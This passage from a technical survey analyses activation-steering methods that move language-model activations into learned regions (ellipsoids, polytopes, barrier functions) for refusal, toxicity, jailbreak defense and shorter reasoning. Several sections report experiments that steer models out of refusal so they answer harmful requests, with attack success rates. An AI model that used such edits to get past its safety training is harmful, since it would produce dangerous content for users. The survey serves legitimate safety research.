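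A region that takes several directions to describe can still be convex, since a polytope can have many faces. The finding that the two kinds of refusal differ is harder to reconcile with convexity. Even if each kind filled its own half-space, the region where the model refuses would be the union of the two, which is generally not convex, while the region where it does not refuse would be the intersection of the two opposite half-spaces, which is convex. Whether projection suits a behavior can therefore depend on whether the engineer wants to cause it or prevent it.

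### The region of typical activations

A probe's half-space extends without limit, so it makes sense to add a region that bounds it. *In-Distribution Steering* builds one from activations recorded where the model shows the wanted behavior. It first reduces the activations to the few directions that account for 40% of their variance. Within those directions it uses the Mahalanobis distance from the mean μ,

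d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how widely the activations spread in each direction. A move of one unit counts for less in a direction where activations vary a lot. The method sets a limit r at the distance that 95% of the recorded activations stay within. The region d(x) ≤ r is an ellipsoid, and therefore convex. In the full activation space it is a cylinder with an ellipsoidal cross-section, because the method puts no limit on the directions it dropped.

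The method adds a fixed steering vector v at the largest strength α that keeps x + αv inside this ellipsoid, which requires solving one quadratic equation. If no α puts x + αv inside, the method uses the α that brings it closest. The goal is the strongest edit that stays typical, whereas projecting onto the ellipsoid would make the smallest sufficient edit.

MERA, one of the other methods tested, is nearly a standard projection onto a half-space. Its steering strength is max(0, (λ − v·x)/‖v‖²), which is the one-probe formula from Section 2 with v as the weights and λ as the threshold, so the tests compare a half-space with an ellipsoid. The score below is the share of wrong responses that steering corrected or, if negative, the share of right responses that it made wrong. Perplexity, in brackets, measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, and high values suggest garbled text.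 All figures are averages over six models.

| Open-ended test | Ellipsoid | Half-space (MERA) | Fixed strength of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.86 (5.8) | −0.22 (14.5) | 0.84 (5.1) |
| Hallucination | 0.25 (4.5) | 0.27 (4.8) | 0.06 (4.2) |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.52 (3.9) | 0.49 (3.7) | 0.05 (3.6) |

The half-space method did about as well as the ellipsoid on two tests and far worse on the third, where some of its output was repeated fragments. This failure may be due more to the threshold than to the shape, since the experimenters had calibrated λ on a separate task, spam detection. Still, the ellipsoid limited the degradation without any tuning for each test.

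An ellipsoid, however, fits a curved set poorly. If activations lie on a circle, their mean is the center, so the Mahalanobis distance is zero there and the center counts as the most typical point, even though no activations lie near it.

### Activations that no prompt produces

A stricter notion of "typical" would require that some prompt actually produces the activation. Steering almost never meets it. A model with a limited context window accepts only finitely many prompts, so the activations it can reach without steering are scattered points in a continuous space. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steered activations almost surely miss all of them:

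1. Take any two prompts. Steer the model on the first, run it normally on the second, and compute the squared distance between the two activations.
2. For common types of network, this distance is an analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point.
3. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, which rules out the first case.
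4. With randomly drawn initial weights, the two activations therefore match with probability zero. Ordinary training preserves this, and so does checking every pair of prompts, because there are only finitely many.

The result applies to difference-of-means vectors. Even if someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

A shorter argument works for projection onto a half-space. Each edited activation ends with a probe score exactly equal to the threshold b. The natural activations have only finitely many distinct scores, so for all but finitely many values of b, none of them scores b, and no edited activation matches a natural one.

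Mishra and colleagues also tried to recover prompts from activations in three small models by testing every token in the vocabulary at each position. This worked for all natural activations but failed at the first token for all steered ones. When they instead took the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original prompt back, and the model then gave its ordinary answer.

The theorem covers only exact matches, so it is a poor guide to harm. An edit of a billionth of a unit would almost surely match no prompt, yet it would leave the text unchanged. Any damage depends on the edit's size and direction, and Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close edits come to a match for future work. The theorem also ignores the rounding in real computers, although their experiments gave similar results with heavily rounded weights.

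If a safety test gets a harmful answer by editing a model's activations, that doesn't show that any prompt would get one. In one test, a Llama 3 model with extra adversarial training resisted a simple text-based attack every time, but steering succeeded in 91% of cases. Similar behavior also doesn't imply similar activations. Prompts with many worked examples sometimes overcame refusal, as steering did, even though their activations moved farther from the steered ones.

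### Which distance to minimize

If harm depends on the size and direction of an edit, the choice of distance matters. Instead of straight-line length, a method can minimize eᵀMe for an edit e, where the matrix M sets the price of each direction. For one probe with shortfall s, the cheapest edit is

e = s M⁻¹w / (wᵀM⁻¹w)

This is the ordinary projection when M is the identity matrix. The Mahalanobis distance uses M = Σ⁻¹, which penalizes movement less in high-variance directions, to avoid ending up somewhere unusual. COAST, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, does nearly the opposite. It sets M to the average of xxᵀ over ordinary activations, so eᵀMe is the average of (e·x)². This penalizes movement more in heavily used directions, to avoid disturbing the many features they carry.

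A small example shows how much they differ. The activations have mean zero and two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probe A has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a shortfall of 1, and probe B has weights (0.6, −0.8). The last column gives the cosine between the probes under each distance.

| Distance | Cheapest edit for A | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | (0.60, 0.80) | −0.28 |
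| Mahalanobis | (1.64, 0.02) | 0.97 |
| COAST weighting | (0.01, 1.24) | −0.99 |

All three edits repair A's score exactly, but otherwise differ widely. Under Mahalanobis distance, the smallest edit for A also raises B's score by almost as much, whereas under COAST's weighting it lowers B's score by almost as much. The choice of distance determines how strongly compatible constraints interfere, and therefore how fast alternating projections converge, but it cannot make incompatible constraints compatible. Adapting the algorithms only requires replacing each entry wᵢ·wⱼ of the Gram matrix with wᵢᵀM⁻¹wⱼ.

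Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models away from refusal. They measured the share of harmful requests that the steered models answered (the attack success rate) and the models' accuracy on six general benchmarks. At the same attack success rate, models steered with COAST were up to 20% more accurate than models steered by adding a fixed vector. COAST's attack success rate was up to 30% higher than that of Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane.

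The fairest test of the weighting is the comparison with Slerp, which also preserves an activation's length and reaches the same target score, but treats all directions alike. Averaged over steering strengths, the differences were small:

| Model | Attack success rate, Slerp → COAST | Benchmark accuracy, Slerp → COAST |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% → 52.1% | 66.0% → 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% → 54.8% | 60.1% → 60.4% |
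| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% → 6.9% | 71.4% → 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% → 19.5% | 71.9% → 72.2% |

With 100 questions per benchmark, accuracy differences this small could easily be chance. Most of COAST's advantage over the other methods seems to come from what it shares with Slerp. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the cases where Slerp outperformed COAST to their optimizer's step size. The close link between weighted cost and lost accuracy (Section 1) is also inconclusive, because it comes from varying the steering strength, and a stronger edit is larger by almost any measure.

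A third option is to measure an edit by how much it changes the model's output. Dual steering takes this approach, using the geometry of softmax, the function that turns a model's final scores into token probabilities. At the last layer, token j has score uⱼ·x, where uⱼ is a fixed vector for that token. We can define the distance from x to y as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their output probabilities p(x) and p(y), a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Minimizing it subject to w·y ≥ b, when the constraint is not already met, gives

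Σ pⱼ(y)uⱼ − Σ pⱼ(x)uⱼ = λw

for some positive λ. Ordinary projection moves the activation along w. Here the average token vector, weighted by probability, moves along w instead, and the activation follows whatever path achieves that. The divergence is a convex function of y, so the problem remains convex with several half-spaces, although it is no longer a quadratic program.

Under this distance, the same edit can have a different size in different contexts, which a fixed matrix M can't capture. Suppose only two tokens are possible and the first has probability p. If a small edit changes the difference between their logits by a set amount, the resulting distance is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the model is evenly split and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, so the distance is about 25 times as large in the first case.

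The formula is exact only at the last layer, and it accounts only for effects on the next token. Most steering happens at earlier layers, where an edit passes through many more layers and can also influence later tokens. Measuring distance by output at those layers requires the derivatives of all the remaining layers. Wurgaft and colleagues searched backward from outputs to activations on the same principle, but they needed a separate optimization for each path, which would be slow to repeat at every token.

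## Experiments that project activations into one learned region

Researchers have tested projection with three kinds of learned region: a slab, a polytope with dozens of flat faces, and a polytope with eight. On most tests, moving activations into the region changed the model's text as intended. But each region represents only one behavior; even the dozens of faces were all learned from a single "safe" or "unsafe" label. These experiments therefore can't show whether a model can satisfy separate constraints, such as truthfulness and harmlessness, at once.

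### Keeping one probe score within bounds

LiSeCo, the method of Cheng and Amo Alonso, trains a linear probe at each layer and keeps its output between a lower bound l and an upper bound u. The output is ν(w·x), where ν is a strictly increasing function such as the sigmoid, which turns a score into a probability. Their theorem gives the smallest edit e that brings the output within the bounds. If the output is above u, that edit is

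e = (ν⁻¹(u) − w·x) w/‖w‖²

If the output is below l, l replaces u in the formula, and if it is within the bounds, the edit is zero. This is the one-probe formula from Section 2, with the bounds converted from probabilities to scores. For the sigmoid, ν⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), so an upper bound of 0.005 corresponds to a score of −5.29. An activation with a predicted toxicity of 50% has a score of 0 and must move a distance of 5.29/‖w‖. Doubling the bound to 0.01 shortens that distance by only 13%.

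The theorem covers one layer at a time. Cheng and Amo Alonso first consider minimizing the total squared length of the edits at all layers, accounting for how each edit changes later activations. That problem isn't convex because the layers are not linear, so they instead find the smallest edit at each layer in turn. The total may be larger than necessary, but every edited activation still meets its bounds.

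#### Toxicity, sentiment and language

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. For toxicity, they trained the probes on about 24,000 online comments, using an existing classifier's scores as labels. They then gave each model nontoxic ten-word openings. The unsteered model had continued half of these in a toxic way. The sentiment test worked similarly, and in the language test they tried to make the models write Spanish.

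They compared LiSeCo with three alternatives. The first was prompting an instruction-tuned version of the model. The second, ActAdd, adds the difference between the activations for two contrasting words. The third, Linear AcT, rescales and shifts each number in an activation to make toxic activations resemble non-toxic ones. LiSeCo reduced negative sentiment about as well as Linear AcT and better than prompting or ActAdd, and it kept the text about as natural as the unsteered model's. It was also competitive on toxicity, although that test had only 160 to 186 prompts per model. The classifier that labeled the training comments also scored the results, so the probes may have learned quirks in its judgments that human readers would not share.

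The language test results depend heavily on which layers the program edits. The table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, with perplexity in brackets.

| Layers edited | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.44 (10.6) | 0.46 (10.2) | 0.47 (16.2) |
| Middle only | 0.78 (9.0) | 0.46 (11.1) | 0.57 (8.6) |
| Last only | 0.40 (8.6) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.42 (7.8) |
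| Layer 8 onward | 0.99 (11.0) | 0.92 (10.6) | 0.99 (11.8) |
| All | 0.99 (21.5) | 0.96 (10.4) | 0.98 (41.8) |

Half of the language test's prompts were already in Spanish, so values near 0.45 may mean that steering had almost no effect. Yet the edit at the last layer satisfies that layer's probe exactly, just before the model chooses a token. A probe can therefore detect the language along a direction that barely influences the next word. Editing every layer worked about as well as starting at layer 8, but roughly doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's.

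#### From probe scores to text

To test finer control, Cheng and Amo Alonso set narrow bands for the probe's output, centered on target values from 0.01 to 0.99. The outputs landed in the bands, as the formula guarantees. Higher targets produced more toxic, negative or English text, but the share of such text didn't equal the target. Steering covered the full range for language, a narrower range for sentiment and the narrowest for toxicity.

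The guarantee would extend to text if the probe's output always matched the score of the resulting text (Section 1). This condition is very demanding because a linear probe gives the same output for any two activations with the same w·x, so those activations would have to lead to equally toxic text, however much they differ in other directions. A weaker condition would be enough to keep toxicity low, namely that the text is within the bounds whenever the edited activation is. Researchers can test this condition on the activations that occur in practice, and the toxicity results show that it sometimes fails.

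LiSeCo also worked less well when the prompt already had the unwanted attribute. Gemma, for example, often continued an English prompt in English for several words before switching to Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore recommend LiSeCo for preventing a behavior, not for reversing one that has already begun.

### Learning many facets from one label

Safety Polytope (SaP), the method of Chen and colleagues, learns a region with many flat faces, or facets. An encoder first turns an activation x into a list of 16,384 features f(x). Facet k then sets an upper limit ξₖ on the score φₖ·f(x), where φₖ is a vector of learned weights. Apart from penalties that keep the weights small and most features at zero, training minimizes

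Σ over safe examples Σₖ [κ + φₖ·f − ξₖ]₊ + Σ over unsafe examples [κ − φ_z·f + ξ_z]₊

where [a]₊ means a if a is positive and zero otherwise. A safe example adds nothing to the loss if it stays below every limit by the margin κ. An unsafe example adds nothing if it exceeds just one limit, that of facet z, by the same margin. By default, z is the facet that the example violates most. The training program reassigns some examples to other facets that they violate, so that a few facets don't end up with all the examples.

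The examples for the main experiments came from the models' answers to adversarial prompts in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. Chen and colleagues recorded an activation at layer 20 for every token and gave it the label of the whole answer. An ordinary word in a harmful answer therefore counts as unsafe, which adds noise to the labels.

#### An approximate projection

SaP looks for the activation y in the region that minimizes the total absolute change from the original activation x, ‖y − x‖₁. This favors different edits than minimizing straight-line distance would. For example, if a single linear constraint has weights (0.6, 0.8) and a shortfall of 1, minimizing straight-line distance gives the edit (0.6, 0.8). Minimizing total absolute change gives (0, 1.25), which changes only the coordinate with the larger weight.

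In practice, the program takes 100 gradient steps to reduce

‖y − x‖₁ + λ₁ Σₖ [φₖ·f(y) − ξₖ]₊ + λ₂ Σₖ min(0, φₖ·f(y) − ξₖ)

The second term penalizes violations with a fixed weight λ₁, so the result may still lie outside the region. With one flat constraint, for instance, making no edit minimizes the objective unless λ₁ times the largest weight exceeds 1. The third term becomes more negative as the activation moves deeper into the region, so a positive λ₂ favors moving further than necessary. Chen and colleagues set λ₂ to zero for Ministral-8B. For Qwen2-1.5B they set it to 5,000 and λ₁ to only 10, so the search for that model poorly approximates finding the nearest safe activation.

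The search also takes a lot of computation. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the encoder has about 67 million weights, and each gradient step uses them roughly twice. A hundred steps take about 13 billion multiplications, nearly twice as many as a seven-billion-weight model needs to process the token.

#### When the region is convex

Each feature has the form max(0, a·x + c), where a and c are learned, and is a convex function of the activation. If all the weights in φₖ are zero or positive, the facet's score is a sum of convex functions, and the activations that keep it below the limit form a convex set. If some weights are negative, the set may not be convex. For example, with a one-dimensional activation x and the features max(0, x) and max(0, −x), weights of 1 and 1 with a limit of 1 give |x| ≤ 1, a single segment, while weights of −1 and −1 with a limit of −1 give |x|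 ≥ 1, two separate pieces. SaP's training doesn't keep the weights from becoming negative, so the region may not be convex, and gradient steps may end at a point that isn't the nearest one in the region.

#### Attack tests

Chen and colleagues trained a separate region for each model, using the three HarmBench attacks that worked best against that model. They then ran eight HarmBench tests and one based on JailbreakBench, another safety benchmark. The table gives average attack success rates over all nine.

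| Model | No defense | SaP steering | Refusal outside SaP's region | Steering with an ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% | 0.02% | 5% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% | 0.2% | 41% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% | 12% | 16% |

The average for Qwen2 combines two very different results. On the JailbreakBench test, attacks succeeded every time with or without steering. On the eight HarmBench tests, steering reduced the average attack success rate from 18.5% to 0.8%.

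The refusal column shows results for a simpler method, which outputs "Sorry" as soon as an activation leaves the same region. This method blocked attacks at least as well as steering did, but it reduced Ministral's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 63.4% to 28.5%. With steering, accuracy was 63.3%. When the region wrongly excludes a harmless activation, steering makes a small edit, which does much less damage than a refusal.

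Chen and colleagues saw incoherent answers under many of the attacks, especially from Ministral. An incoherent answer counts as a successful defense, so a low attack success rate doesn't mean that the steered answers were good. Results on ordinary prompts were better. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations out of ten, Llama2 scored 0.6 points higher with steering, Ministral 1.1 points higher and Qwen2 0.5 points lower. Chen and colleagues attributed these differences to fluctuations in the grading.

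The last column replaces the polytope with a standard neural network classifier of about the same size and applies the same steering procedure. This classifier was more accurate than the polytope on all three models (97% compared with 91% on Llama2), but it was worse for steering on all three. Accuracy on recorded activations is therefore a poor guide to how well a classifier works for steering. Chen and colleagues credit the polytope's geometry for its better results, but the two classifiers also had different training losses, and the polytope's region is not necessarily convex.

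Comparing results with and without the encoder tests convexity more directly, because without the encoder the region is a true polytope in activation space. These are the average attack success rates on seven HarmBench tests.

| Model | No defense | SaP without encoder | SaP with encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.8% | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 47.9% | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 14.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

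The convex region worked very well for Qwen2 but not at all for Ministral. Chen and colleagues suggest that flat facets are easier to fit to Qwen2's activations, which have 1,536 dimensions rather than 4,096. The encoder's success with the other two models doesn't prove that their safe activations form a non-convex set, because the encoder also gives the facets four times as many dimensions. Still, with this way of training and steering, a convex region was not enough for every model. The next section covers a rerun of SaP by other researchers.

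### How many facets a region needs

With 20 facets, the attack success rate for Llama2 on seven HarmBench tests fell below 0.1%. The other two models kept improving up to about 30 facets. But Chen and colleagues found that examples in the training data rarely violated many of the facets, so the number of facets overstates how complex the region is.

Extra facets help less with classification. BeaverTails is a collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 categories of harm. On all categories together, one facet classified 80% to 81% of examples correctly, and the selected polytopes reached 80% to 82%. The gain was larger for some individual categories. On Llama2, accuracy for misinformation rose from 55% with one facet, little better than chance, to 75.5% with ten.

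Chen and colleagues trained SaP without category labels, but some facets still specialized. One responded mainly to words about kidnapping and another to words about bullying. These specialized facets are the closest SaP comes to separate constraints, but an engineer can't choose before training what each facet will detect or what its threshold will be.

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* trains a separate region for each BeaverTails category, which gives the engineer more control. When facets started in random directions, the best number of facets for Qwen2-1.5B ranged from 5 to 25, and many of the extra ones duplicated each other. To address this, the training program clusters the unsafe examples using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few active features. The program then starts one facet at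 the center of each cluster. With this method, two facets sufficed for 12 of the 14 categories on the larger Qwen3.5-9B, mostly with accuracies of 95% to 99%. On Qwen2-1.5B, the simpler regions sometimes reduced accuracy, as for child abuse, where it fell from 93% to 83%.

The number two partly reflects the program's use of the silhouette score to choose how many clusters to make. The score compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, so the program could not choose fewer than two. A single half-space might have done nearly as well for some categories.

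The same paper compares flat facets with cones around the unsafe activations. A single model for all categories classified 95.6% of examples correctly with 36 cones and 94.0% with 36 flat facets. Nine of the cones had opened to 90 degrees, which makes them half-spaces. Part of the gap may come from scaling, since the program normalized the cones' axes but not the facets' weight vectors. The cones' 1.6-point advantage is a weak reason to give up a convex safe region, where the nearest point is always unique.

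None of these regions has been tested for steering, but one polytope was used to filter 482 prompts to Qwen2-1.5B. The filter raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1% but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 96.5% to 89.3%. It increased over-refusal and added little protection, even though such polytopes have good accuracy on BeaverTails.

### An exact projection that shortens reasoning

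Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and they often keep checking their work after finding the answer. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (Hou, Li and You, 2026) uses projection to reduce this extra checking. Unlike SaP, its method finds the exact nearest point in a region that is convex by construction.

#### Building the region

They build the region in four steps:

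1. For each of 300 math problems, the model writes an ordinary solution and a compact one. For the compact version, the prompt includes the correct answer and asks for a direct derivation.
2. The program records the activation at each paragraph break, at one layer. It reduces each activation to between 10 and 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most.
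3. It sorts the activations from the ordinary solutions into eight clusters and fits a flat boundary between each cluster and the activations from the compact solutions.
4. It moves each boundary outward to keep at least 90% of the compact activations, and their mean, on the inner side.

If z is a reduced activation, the constraint for cluster m is

w_m·z ≤ max(90th percentile of w_m·z among compact activations, w_m·z̄)

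where z̄ is the mean of the compact activations. That mean satisfies all eight constraints, so the region can't be empty.

Including the mean places the overlap of the eight half-spaces close to activations the model produces. This is more useful than ensuring that they overlap, because eight half-spaces in ten or more dimensions would almost certainly overlap anyway (Section 4). Separately trained probes for different behaviors might not share a point near those activations.

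The region has two weaknesses. Each boundary keeps 90% of the compact activations, but different boundaries can exclude different activations, so in the worst case only 20% satisfy all eight. The region is also unbounded, because enclosing a region in ten dimensions takes at least 11 half-spaces and this one has eight. An activation can therefore be arbitrarily far from the examples in some directions and still need no edit.

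#### Solving the quadratic program in advance

At each paragraph break, the program computes the reduced activation z = Ux, where the rows of U are the retained directions, and finds the nearest point z′ in the region. It then adds only the difference back to the full activation:

x′ = x + Uᵀ(z′ − z)

The rest of the activation does not change. The result is also the nearest feasible point in the full space, because the shortest edit lies in the span of the constraint directions (Section 2).

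Hou and colleagues solve most of the problem before the model runs. Once we know which constraints are active, the answer is a fixed linear function of z plus a constant. The two probes in Section 2, for example, divide the plane into four zones, one for each set of active constraints. Eight constraints give at most 256 zones. The program stores a formula for each zone, so at run time the graphics processor only finds the right zone and applies its formula. This takes 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.7 to 5.3 for a general solver, and the stored formulas use less than 2 megabytes of memory.

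#### Accuracy, length and speed

On the math problems, solutions whose activations lay farther from the region tended to be longer (rank correlation 0.50) and were more often wrong. Projecting activations into the region tests whether moving them also changes the reasoning. The table shows results on MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, and AIME 2025, a harder competition. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens, without and with projection.

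| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 82.1% (4,476) → 83.2% (2,949) | 17.3% (11,811) → 26.7% (8,502) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6% (3,647) → 92.2% (2,599) | 26.9% (11,209) → 39.0% (9,042) |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.2% (4,587) → 95.8% (3,550) | 60.2% (16,835) → 67.1% (14,809) |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% (4,559) → 96.8% (3,510) | 67.1% (16,019) → 70.4% (13,144) |

Across six benchmarks, including programming and science questions, projection reduced the number of tokens by 11.8% to 52.8% and raised accuracy in every case. Many of the accuracy gains are small, such as the 0.6 percentage points on MATH500, which amount to three questions.

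The larger gains on AIME seem to come mostly from greater reliability on problems the models could already solve. Hou and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem. For the smallest model, the share of problems with at least one correct answer was 40% both with and without projection, even though average accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Some of the gain may also come from shorter reasoning, which makes the two R1 models less likely to reach their 16,384-token limit before answering.

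As intended, the average number of words associated with rechecking fell from 28.5 to 6 in the smallest model's MATH500 solutions. A region built from grade-school math problems also raised that model's AIME score from 17.3% to 23.3%, so the region doesn't just capture features of one set of questions.

Hou and colleagues compared projection with SEAL, which steers with a vector instead of a region. Projection was more accurate in all 24 combinations of model and benchmark, and used fewer tokens in 23. This is good evidence that a region can work better than a steering vector for a single behavior. The size of the advantage is less certain, because Hou and colleagues tuned their own method on MATH500 but ran the other methods with default settings. ReBalance, which adjusts a steering vector according to the model's confidence, was slightly more accurate than projection in three of the 24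 combinations.

On MATH500, projection reduced the time per request by 25% to 38%, including the time spent on the edits. Almost all of the reduction came from generating fewer tokens, since the number of tokens per second stayed close to the unsteered rate or rose slightly. With the general solver, the reduction was only 11% to 21%, so solving the program in advance made a practical difference even though the program is tiny.

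Hou and colleagues also tried pushing activations beyond the nearest point in the region, which saved few additional tokens and lowered accuracy. With four or fewer half-spaces, the savings were small, probably because the region was too loose. Unlike SaP's surplus facets, most of these eight half-spaces therefore seem to contribute to the savings, although they all serve the single aim of concise reasoning. Hou and colleagues tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and they leave open whether concise reasoning forms a similar region in much larger models.

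## Experiments that combine separately trained constraints

BarrierSteer, a method by Tran and colleagues, seems to be the closest anyone has come to steering a language model with several separately trained constraints at once. One experiment combined 14 constraints, each trained on a different category of harm, and the share of harmful answers fell from 22.77% to 0.86%. But all 14 push the model away from harm, so the experiment hardly tests conflicts between constraints. The settings that produced the 0.86% rate also require very large edits.

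### How BarrierSteer edits an activation

A barrier function b gives each activation a score that is zero or positive inside a region and negative outside it. For a linear probe, b(x) is the probe's score minus its threshold. BarrierSteer usually computes b with a neural network, so the boundary can curve and the region need not be convex. For Qwen2-1.5B, each network has about 5.9 million weights, compared with 1,537 for a linear barrier.

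The method comes from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to change a robot's planned motion as little as possible while keeping it safe. Tran and colleagues treat the activations at successive tokens as the path of a moving object. At token t, the program does the following:

1. It computes the activation xₜ and the change since the previous token, u₀ = xₜ − xₜ₋₁.
2. If every barrier score bₖ(xₜ) is zero or positive, it leaves the activation alone.
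3. Otherwise, it computes the gradient gₖ of each barrier function at xₜ, which is the direction in which that score rises fastest.
4. It finds the change u nearest to u₀ that satisfies gₖ·u ≥ −αbₖ(xₜ) for every k.
5. It replaces the activation with xₜ₋₁ + u.

Step 4 is the quadratic program from Section 2, with gradients in place of probe weights. Each linearized constraint is a half-space, so this step is a convex projection even if the true regions are not convex.

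However, the result is usually not the nearest safe activation. For example, if a one-dimensional activation has b(x) = x and the model's new activation is −1, the nearest safe point is 0. With a steering strength α of 0.01, the program moves the new activation to 2.01 if the previous one was 2, but only to −0.99 if the previous one was −1. If the previous one was −3, the program makes no edit because the score is already rising.

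When an activation is outside the region, the program cancels any drop in the score since the previous token, no matter how small α is. This may explain why a strength of only 0.001 reduced the average success rate of nine attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.89% to 0.20%.

Tran and colleagues prove that each update shrinks a violation by at least a factor of e^(−α) if their approximation of the model's behavior holds. But the proof applies the change u to xₜ, whereas the program applies it to xₜ₋₁, which is why the violation in the last case does not shrink. They also state that one update may not bring an activation inside the region.

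### Merging the barriers into one

By default, BarrierSteer replaces all K barriers with a single one before computing the edit:

β(x) = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁(x)) + … + e^(−κb_K(x)))

Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, use this log-sum-exp formula to give a robot one smooth constraint instead of many. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, e^(−κ min b), and at most K times as large. Taking logarithms and dividing by −κ gives

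min b − ln(K)/κ ≤ β ≤ min b

If β is zero or positive, every separate score is too, so the merged region lies inside the true intersection. How much smaller it is depends on κ. In Tran and colleagues' main attack tests, which use four barriers and κ = 100, β is at most 0.014 below the lowest score, which is only slightly conservative. Their experiment with 14 barriers uses κ = 0.01, and β can be 264 below the lowest score.

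With only one constraint left, the quadratic program reduces to the one-probe formula:

x′ = xₜ + max(0, −αβ − ∇β·u₀) ∇β/‖∇β‖²

The merged gradient ∇β is a weighted average of the separate gradients, with more weight on constraints with lower scores. If κ is large, almost all the weight goes to the worst violation. If κ is small, the weights are nearly equal, and β is close to the average score minus ln(K)/κ.

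This example uses the two conflicting probes from Section 3, whose cosine is −0.6, with α = 1, and ignores the model's own movement between tokens. When both scores are 1 below their thresholds and κ = 100, the merged edit is 2.25 units long, almost the same as the smallest edit that satisfies both probes (2.24). With κ = 0.01, it points the same way but is 157 units long. If A's score is 1 below its threshold and B's is only 0.5 below, the program with κ = 100 repairs only A, which increases B's shortfall to 1.1. Solving for the two strengths exactly would have satisfied both probes.

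Merging constraints can also hide a contradiction between them. Molnar and Ames prove a version of Farkas' lemma (Section 4), which rules out a contradiction only if every nonnegative combination of the separate constraints passes its test. Merging tests only one combination, so the merged constraint has a solution whenever ∇β is not zero, even if no change satisfies all the separate constraints at once.

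If every barrier is linear, the merged region is still convex. *Control Barrier Corridors* (2026) warns that merging curved barriers often produces a region that is not convex. In its robot example, a small smoothing parameter also made the estimated distance to obstacles inaccurate.

BarrierSteer has two alternatives to merging. The first solves the full quadratic program. The second keeps only the two most violated barriers and applies the two-probe formula from Section 2, with gradients as the weights. The formula for the second method in the paper's appendix has a sign error. It keeps the positive part of a number that is negative exactly when an edit is needed, so it would leave violations uncorrected.

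### The experiment with 14 barriers

WildGuardMix is a collection of prompts in 14 risk categories, including cyberattacks, fraud, private information and violence. For each category, Tran and colleagues trained a barrier on Qwen2-1.5B's answers to 320 prompts and set aside 80 other prompts for testing. They steered the model on all 1,120 test prompts, using either one barrier or all 14. The table shows the share of harmful answers, which was 22.77% without steering.

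| Constraints enforced | Neural barriers | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| One barrier, average of 14 | 4.74% | not reported |
| Two most violated | 10.60% | 12.44% |
| All 14, quadratic program | 1.82% | 8.87% |
| All 14, merged with κ = 0.01 | 0.86% | 2.89% |

The model gave about 10 harmful answers with the merged barriers, compared with 255 without steering. Separately trained networks can thus work together without retraining, which is useful in practice.

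This result provides little evidence about conflict between constraints, though, because each barrier also reduced harmful answers in other categories. The worst single barrier, trained on toxic language, reduced the harmful rate to 6.61%, and the best, trained on defamation, reduced it to 2.95%. Each category supplied only 80 of the 1,120 prompts, so a barrier that prevented harmful answers only in its own category could have lowered the rate by at most 7.1 percentage points. The average drop was 18 points, so most of it came from other categories. In addition, a refusal satisfies all 14 constraints, but it would not satisfy one that required helpfulness.

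The results' sensitivity to κ raises a further doubt. The harmful rate stayed between 0.7% and 1.6% for values from 0.01 to 0.5, rose to 4.26% at κ = 1, and was between 7.6% and 9.0% for every tested value from 2 to 50. So when the merged barrier closely followed the lowest score, the 14 barriers combined did worse than a single barrier did on average.

Tran and colleagues explain that a small κ takes more of the constraints into account. But a small κ also lowers β by up to ln(K)/κ, which is 264 here, and so requires a much longer edit. The exact quadratic program accounts for all 14 constraints without that offset, and it left about twice as many harmful answers as the merged barrier. Some of the merged barrier's advantage may therefore come from its longer edits. Molnar and Ames include an adjustable offset in their general formula, and an experiment that used it to cancel ln(K)/κ could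 separate this explanation from Tran and colleagues' explanation.

Stronger steering is likely to increase over-refusal or reduce general ability, but Tran and colleagues measured neither in this experiment. They did test the effect of κ on Gemma-2-9B with four barriers and α = 0.2, where MMLU accuracy was 71% with κ = 100 and 44% with κ = 1. The largest possible offset at κ = 1 is 1.4, and in the 14-barrier experiment it was about 190 times as large. Incoherent answers would count as safe, as with SaP. The classifier that labeled the training data also scored the results, as in LiSeCo's toxicity test.

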